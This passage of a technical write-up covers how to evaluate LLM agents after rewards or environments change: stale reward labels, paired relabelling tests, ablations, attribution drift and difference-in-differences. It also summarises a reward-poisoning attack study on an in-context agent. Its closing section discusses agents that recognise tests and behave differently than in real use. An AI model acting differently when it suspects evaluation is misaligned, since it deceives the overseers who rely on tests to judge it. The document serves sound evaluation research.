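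The same behaviour could lose the models many rewards after a reversal. With the least random settings, DeepSeek switched after 2% of its losses, Gemini after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. If the better arm's chance of a reward fell to 25% and these rates stayed the same, DeepSeek would take about 67 trials on average to try the other arm, Gemini 133 and GPT-4.1 13. But the models might switch more readily after a long run of losses, so only a test with a reversal can show whether they would adapt.

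More random sampling isn't a good substitute for checking. At the most random settings, Gemini's average reward on the unequal arms fell to 50.1, about what it would have earned by choosing at random. An agent that adapts well should explore more when recent rewards suggest a change.

### Stale reward labels

An agent's stored records often include the reward for each past action. Suppose the company used to give an order a reward of 1 if it arrived within a week, but now gives 1 if fewer than 2% of the items are defective:

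| Past order | Delivery time | Defects | Recorded reward | Reward under the current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 3 days | 8% | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier B | 10 days | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The delivery times and defect rates are still valid evidence, but the recorded rewards are out of date. An agent that knows the new rule can work out the new rewards from the defect rates and order from B, while one that follows the recorded rewards will order from A.

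Keeping outcomes separate from rewards also helps an agent identify an unannounced change. If a new order from A has the same delivery time and defect rate as before but earns 0, the reward rule has probably changed. If the defect rate has changed, the supplier's performance may have changed too. In most bandit tests, the reward is the only outcome the agent sees, so a reversal doesn't test whether the agent can distinguish these changes.

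Stale labels can also affect which records the agent receives. A retriever that favours highly rewarded episodes, like that of Schmied and colleagues, could keep supplying episodes that succeeded only under the old rule. If the agent has only a condensed lesson, such as "prefer supplier A", it can't re-score the order.

### What corrupted rewards can show

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied an agent that sees false rewards. The agent is a small transformer trained to predict the best action from a history of choices and rewards. During testing, its weights stayed fixed while an attacker altered about 40% of the rewards it saw. The researchers also trained a second version against such attacks.

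They measured regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm. With five arms and 500 choices, random choice would have a regret of about 167. The table includes Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that chooses each arm according to the probability that it is best:

| Agent | True rewards | Attack designed for the original transformer | Random alterations |
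|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Transformer trained against attacks | 13.0 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 34.2 |

The extra training more than halved the regret under a designed attack, but it didn't help against random alterations. It also worked less well against an attacker that adapted to the agent's choices. An agent trained against fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1 against this attacker, compared with 37.1 for one trained against adaptive attacks. These agents seem to have learned which kinds of false reward to expect, and their robustness may not extend to other kinds.

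Training an agent to resist false rewards can also make it worse at using true ones. In a grid game with two goals, this training raised the average score under an attack from 143.5 to 267.5, but lowered the score with true rewards from 306.8 to 267.4.

The attacker in these experiments changed rewards at random moments, so most of the rewards in the context were still correct, and some of the false ones may have been implausibly high or low. Stale labels look normal and are consistent with one another because they all follow the same former rule. An agent that resists corrupted rewards therefore may not handle stale ones.

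### A paired test that relabels rewards

To test this directly, an evaluator can save one set of retrieved records and make copies that differ only in their reward labels. The prompt states the current rule in every copy. In the example with delivery times and defects, three kinds of agent would behave as follows:

| Reward labels | Re-scores the outcomes | Follows the labels | Ignores the records |
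|---|---|---|---|
| From the old rule | B | A | Guesses |
| From the current rule | B | B | Guesses |
| Removed | B | Guesses | Guesses |

The harm from stale labels is:

stale-label effect = J(current labels) − J(old labels)

*J* is again the agent's expected reward, measured under the current rule. If the correct order earns a reward of 1, the effect is 1 for the agent that follows the labels and 0 for the other two. As with the stale-context score, the evaluator also has to report *J* for each condition to identify the agent that ignores its records.

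The evaluator should also change or remove any comments that reflect the old score, such as "Great result, use A again". As a control, the evaluator can multiply every reward by 10, including those in the stated rule, which shouldn't change the order of the options. When Li and colleagues rescaled or shifted the scores in their tasks, GPT-4o's pattern of decisions stayed broadly the same.

If the prompt doesn't state the new rule and every record predates it, the agent has good reason to follow the old labels. In a harder version of the test, the evaluator leaves the rule out but adds a few recent orders scored under it. The agent then has to infer the new rule and apply it to the older records. If it succeeds only when the prompt states the rule, it can re-score its evidence but has trouble noticing that it needs to.

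The evaluator can then change the labels in the whole store and repeat the test with the retriever running. If old labels do more harm than they did with the fixed set of records, they are also causing the retriever to select worse evidence.

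## Which measurements remain valid after a change

Most tests of evidence use compare what an agent did with a standard for what it should have done, such as a relevance label, a correct answer or a reference weight. After the environment or the reward changes, an evaluator can still delete a report and record how the agent's belief changes. But the standard may be out of date, and an evaluator who keeps using it may mark good behaviour as a failure or miss a real failure.

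### Labels and oracle evidence

Suppose both suppliers have moved to new factories and a new ordinary report names A. The agent's search returns the three old reports but misses the new one. Under the old relevance labels, recall is still 1 and precision is still 2/3. But only the new report is relevant now, so both are 0 under current labels.

A benchmark's correct answers also need updating after a change. Ren and Zhang built their tests of silent changes on AppWorld, a benchmark that scores each result against a fixed correct answer. After their changes, this scoring would have counted correct behaviour as failure, so they worked out new correct answers for all 3,608 versions of the simulated apps.

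Changes that are harmless on their own can also alter the correct answer when combined with others. Ren and Zhang confirmed that their background changes, such as adding unrelated contacts, left the correct result the same in all 678 tasks that used them. But when they combined these changes with ones meant to matter, the two interacted in 40 tasks and altered the correct target. An evaluator therefore has to recalculate the answers for the full environment the agent faces, not for each change separately.

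### When the oracle gain shrinks or turns negative

The four-condition ratio divides the gain from the tested context by the gain from oracle evidence. After the move, an agent that still counts the old reports orders from B even with the new report in its context. Its expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.50 with no evidence. If the evaluator updates the correct answers but keeps the old reports as oracle evidence, the agent also scores 0.20 in the oracle condition. The ratio is then (0.20 − 0.50)/(0.20 − 0.50) = 1, which indicates perfect use of evidence even though the old reports misled the agent. If the evaluator uses the new report as oracle evidence instead, the oracle score is 0.80 and the ratio is −1.

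Xia's rule excludes groups with a zero or negative denominator, so it would exclude the false 1 but keep a group whose denominator is positive and very small. If the only new report came from a source that is right 60% of the time, the oracle gain in the denominator would be 0.10. An error of 0.05 in the agent's measured score would then change the ratio by 0.5.

The excluded groups can also differ before and after a change. A model may have known the old answers without any evidence but not the new ones, so groups excluded before the change now count. The evaluator should compare only groups valid in both periods and report the original scores for the rest. Small samples make this harder. When Xia increased the HotpotQA sample for three models from 200 questions to 500, the share of excluded groups fell from about a quarter to between 7% and 17%, so some exclusions in the smaller sample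 were probably due to chance.

### Ablation effects and edited evidence

An ablation still measures dependence after a change, but the correct result may be different. For an ideal purchasing agent, removing the original inspector's report should lower the log-odds of B by these amounts:

| Situation | Correct fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Before the move | 2.94 |
| After a move that the agent knows about | 0 |
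| When the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a move | 1.30 |
| After the suppliers return to their old factories | 2.94 |

An effect near zero is a success in the second row, although it is a fault in the first. An agent that never reads inspectors' reports would also show zero effect in the second row, so the evaluator needs results for the same report from before and after the move. If the evaluator uses rescoring, the agent also has to respond again after the change. Otherwise the test measures the report's effect on an old order that the agent may no longer have reason to place.

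A change can also expose dependence on context that parametric knowledge used to hide. If a fact changes, the agent's weights no longer contain the current version, so deleting the document that states it may start to have a large effect. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent has started to rely on its context more.

The edited version of a document in a counterfactual test can become true after a change. Suppose the evaluator edits the inspector's report to falsely name A as the reliable supplier, and a real inspection after the move then finds that A is the reliable one. The distance between the agent's decisions with the two versions still measures how much the agent depends on the report. But a test that requires higher earnings with the original would wrongly fail an agent that follows the edited report, which is now correct. The evaluator should label each version as true or false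 for a stated period and reassess the labels after every change.

### Reference weights and predictable drift

The correct Bayesian weights have to be recalculated if the change affects which evidence is valid or how reliable the sources are. If inspectors are right only 80% of the time at the new factories, the correct weight of their new reports falls from 2.94 to 1.39. An agent that still moves by 2.94 now has a slope of 2.12 for inspectors' reports, although it behaves as it did when its slope was 1. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the agent could have learned that the inspectors had become less accurate.

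If the only change is a newly announced payoff, the evaluator can keep the reference weights and recalculate only the best order. After a hidden reversal of which action is rewarded, the evaluator also needs to recalculate the weights of past rewards.

The possibility of change also affects the martingale score, the slope of an agent's updates against its earlier beliefs. An ideal agent averages zero only if the question stays the same, but "Which supplier is reliable now?" refers to a different date each time the evaluator asks it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that the suppliers move, after which either is equally likely to be the reliable one. With no new evidence, an ideal agent's belief that B is reliable should fall from 0.826 to 0.793 after a month. Its martingale score would be −0.1, which looks like overreaction. The evaluator can avoid this by asking about the same fixed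 date each time, such as whether B was reliable on 1 May.

### Attention and attribution under changing conditions

A method that predicts deletion effects from attention depends on the contexts used to calibrate it. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it may use its attention heads differently in a new context. For example, an agent that knows about the move might attend strongly to the old inspector's report to check its date and reject it. If strong attention usually meant strong influence before the move, the method would now overestimate the report's effect.

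*Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes two checks that an evaluator can repeat after a change. One deletes the *k* sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The other deletes many random sets of sources and compares the predicted and actual results:

agreement = rank correlation(predicted results, actual results)

A value of 1 means the scores rank the deletions correctly, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. If agreement falls after the change but not in runs where nothing changed, the evaluator should recalibrate the method.

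Evidence on how well a fixed set of heads transfers is mixed. Lin and colleagues compared the retrieval heads active at each token with a fixed list of the 20 most common ones. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was only 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. When they extended the list to 100 heads for Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell from 0.35 to 0.12, but the longer list still contained at least 95% of the active heads. Only about 13 heads were active at a time, so the overlap couldn't have averaged more than about 0.13. This contradicts their conclusion that even a longer list misses most of the active heads. *DySCO* reports that heads chosen by how strongly they link a question to its context work well across subjects and types of long-context task. Neither paper tests what happens when part of the context becomes stale.

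Research on simpler models shows that attribution scores can become more or less faithful over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou et al. (2022) trained classifiers on older texts, such as news articles and product reviews, and tested them on newer ones. They used eight methods to pick out the words behind each prediction, then measured how much the prediction changed when they removed those words or kept only those words. The classifiers often became less accurate on newer texts, but the faithfulness of the explanations fell with some methods and rose with others. Attention multiplied by its gradient was the most robust method, and on Yelp reviews it scored more than twice as well as random word choices in every period. But the researchers conclude that keeping only the chosen words is an unreliable test of faithfulness, so some of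 the apparent changes may come from that test.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a fraud detector with fixed parameters on four later batches of 59,054 transactions. The inputs changed over time, but their relationship to fraud showed no detectable change. Ozechi replaced the five features that an attribution method ranked highest with typical values from the training data and measured how far the detector's score moved. This effect fell by 9.1% between the first and last batches. Feature rankings in neighbouring batches still had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so an evaluator who checked only whether the rankings were stable could have missed the decline.

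Ozechi interprets the smaller effect as a loss of faithfulness, but the detector may instead have begun using more features. The five highest-ranked features also had a slightly smaller share of total importance in the last batch. In a second test, on detectors retrained on later data, the original detector's explanations had only 72% to 77% of the effect of new explanations. That result is more relevant when an agent's underlying model is replaced than when its weights stay fixed.

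*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) gives an example where a classifier's average attributions changed drastically because its decision rule had changed. An in-context agent's decision rule can change with its context, so its attributions should sometimes change too. No published study seems to have tested whether attribution scores for a language-model agent still predict the effects of deleting evidence after some of that evidence becomes stale. Until one does, evaluators should repeat a sample of real deletions after each change.

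### Subtracting the drift in a stable arm

A measurement can shift during a test even if the environment stays the same. An agent's history grows as it works, so a decline with context length, like the one in Xia's artificial test, could be mistaken for a response to a change in the environment.

Difference-in-differences (DiD) removes this drift by subtracting the change in a stable arm from the change in the arm where the environment changes. Ren and Zhang applied it to success rates, but it works for other measurements too.

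Suppose an evaluator measures how far each new ordinary report moves a purchasing agent's log-odds. The correct weight is 1.39 throughout, and the context grows from 4K to 16K tokens in both arms:

| Arm | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers move | 1.30 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Nothing changes | 1.30 | 0.95 | −0.35 |

The difference-in-differences (DiD) is −0.60 − (−0.35) = −0.25. Without the stable arm, the evaluator would have attributed the whole 0.60 fall to the move, but 0.35 of it would have happened anyway.

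The calculation assumes that the two arms would have drifted equally if neither had changed. Starting both from the same saved session, as Ye did in the test of failing tools, makes this likely. The contexts may still grow at different rates, because an agent that keeps failing may make more tool calls. The change causes this extra length, but any harm from the length isn't due to stale evidence. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can add neutral text to the shorter context until the lengths match.

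If the correct value changes, the evaluator should apply DiD to the agent's error instead of the raw measurement. If an agent ignores the move, removing the old inspector's report lowers its log-odds by 2.94 both before and after the move, so the raw DiD is 0. An agent that correctly discards the report after the move has a raw DiD of −2.94. If the evaluator measures error as distance from the correct weight, the DiD is 2.94 for the agent that ignores the move and 0 for the agent that discards the report.

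### Locating a failure

Run and Ding recommend using ablations to find out which part of an agent caused a failure after a change. Their survey pairs several kinds of failure with a control condition, and evaluators can extend this approach to every stage between storing evidence and acting on it. The evaluator should first update the labels, correct answers and reference weights, then give the agent only the current oracle evidence. If the agent still fails, the task may be too hard for it even with the right evidence.

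The evaluator then works through these comparisons in order:

| Step | Possible failure | Pair of conditions | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not stored | The agent's store, and the same store with the missing record added; the evaluator selects the records in both | Adding the record corrects the decision |
| 2 | Not retrieved | The retriever's selection and the evaluator's selection from the same store, both shown in full | The evaluator's selection corrects the decision |
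| 3 | Cut from the prompt | The assembled context, and the same retrieved items in full | Restoring the text corrects the decision |
| 4 | Ignored | The item as written, and the item with its finding reversed | The agent's belief and decision stay the same |
| 5 | Misweighted | The context with the item and without it | The change in log-odds differs from the correct weight |
| 6 | Believed but not acted on | Payoffs just below and just above the point where the agent's stated belief implies a different action | The action stays the same |
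| 7 | Valid only before the change | Current evidence alone, and current evidence with the old evidence added | The old evidence makes decisions worse after the change, but not in the stable arm |

The order matters because a report that never reached the context can't affect the agent's decision. An agent can have several faults, so after finding one, the evaluator should correct it and continue through the steps. Steps 1 to 3 are easy to check in logs, but a log shows only that the evidence was missing. Adding the evidence back tests whether its absence caused the wrong decision.

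If the agent stores summaries, the evaluator should compare each summary with the full record, since Run and Ding warn that condensing a history can remove the one event that revealed the change. After a silent change, the agent may have nothing to store until it looks for new information, so the evaluator can compare a normal run with one that begins with a fresh lookup. In step 4, as in any counterfactual test, the evaluator has to reverse every copy of the finding and also try a control edit.

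The supplier case shows why the last step is necessary. After the move, the agent has the new report naming A but orders from B, and its belief in B is 0.543. The new report is in the store, the search results and the prompt, so the agent passes the first three steps. Reversing the report's finding raises the belief in B to 0.95, so the agent hasn't ignored it. Removing the report raises the belief in B to 0.826, a change of 1.39 in log-odds, so the agent gives it the correct weight. The agent also switches its order at the payoff that its stated belief implies. Its belief in A rises to the correct 0.80 only when the evaluator removes the three old reports. The agent is therefore treating the old reports incorrectly, which a test of the new report alone would not reveal.

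### Sample sizes and repeated runs

DiD needs large samples because it combines four averages, each with its own random error. With *n* independent runs in each of the four cells and success rates near 50%:

standard error ≈ 1 / √*n*

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points on either side of the estimate with 100 runs per cell, and about 10 points with 400 runs.

Using the same tasks in both arms can narrow the interval, since differences in difficulty cancel out. With 700 tasks, Ren and Zhang's DiD for the agent without memory was −2.8 points, with an interval from −5.1 to −0.4. With 87 other tasks, it was −3.1 points, but the interval was −9.2 to +3.1, so they couldn't rule out that the change had no effect. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks at random. Treating every attempt as independent would usually make the intervals too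 narrow, since an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

The number of runs needed also depends on the agent. With 16 runs each, Ye's accuracy score in the branch where the first tool group returned had a margin of error of 0.05 for GPT-5.5 but 0.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before choosing a sample size, the evaluator can run the same prompt several times to estimate how much an agent's results vary. Run and Ding recommend reporting how results vary with the timing, frequency and order of changes. Many runs with a single change can measure its effect precisely, but they can't show whether the agent would handle a different change.

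Testing for many possible failures increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of the seven steps has an independent 5% chance of wrongly indicating a failure, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will. The evaluator can require stronger evidence at each step or confirm the suspected failure on new tasks.

### Does the agent recognize the test?

An agent that suspects a test may check its evidence more carefully than it would in normal use, or treat a surprising change as part of the test. Difference-in-differences (DiD) doesn't remove this effect if the change itself causes the suspicion. For example, a group of tools that suddenly stops working may make the agent suspicious in the changed arm but not in the stable arm. The evaluator should therefore record signs that the agent suspects a test separately for each arm.

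Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for words associated with tests and experiments, and found no explicit references in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo V2.5. Those 37 came from 8 of 273 episodes, about 3%. The share of episodes is probably more useful, because one moment of suspicion can influence everything the agent does afterwards. The agents remarked slightly more often that tool results seemed simulated, in 0.01% of DeepSeek's pieces of reasoning and 0.31% of MiMo's.

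A word search can't detect suspicion that the agent doesn't write down. The evaluator can copy the session after the final decision and ask the copy whether it thinks the situation is real, which leaves the original run unaffected. The evaluator should also ask copies of ordinary working sessions the same question, since some models may say that almost anything is a test.

The evaluator can also tell the agent in some runs that it is being tested. If the agent believes this and still treats stale evidence the same way, the result probably isn't explained by the agent recognising the test. If its behaviour changes, the evaluator needs more realistic tasks, or records from actual use, before drawing conclusions about how the agent will handle a change after deployment.
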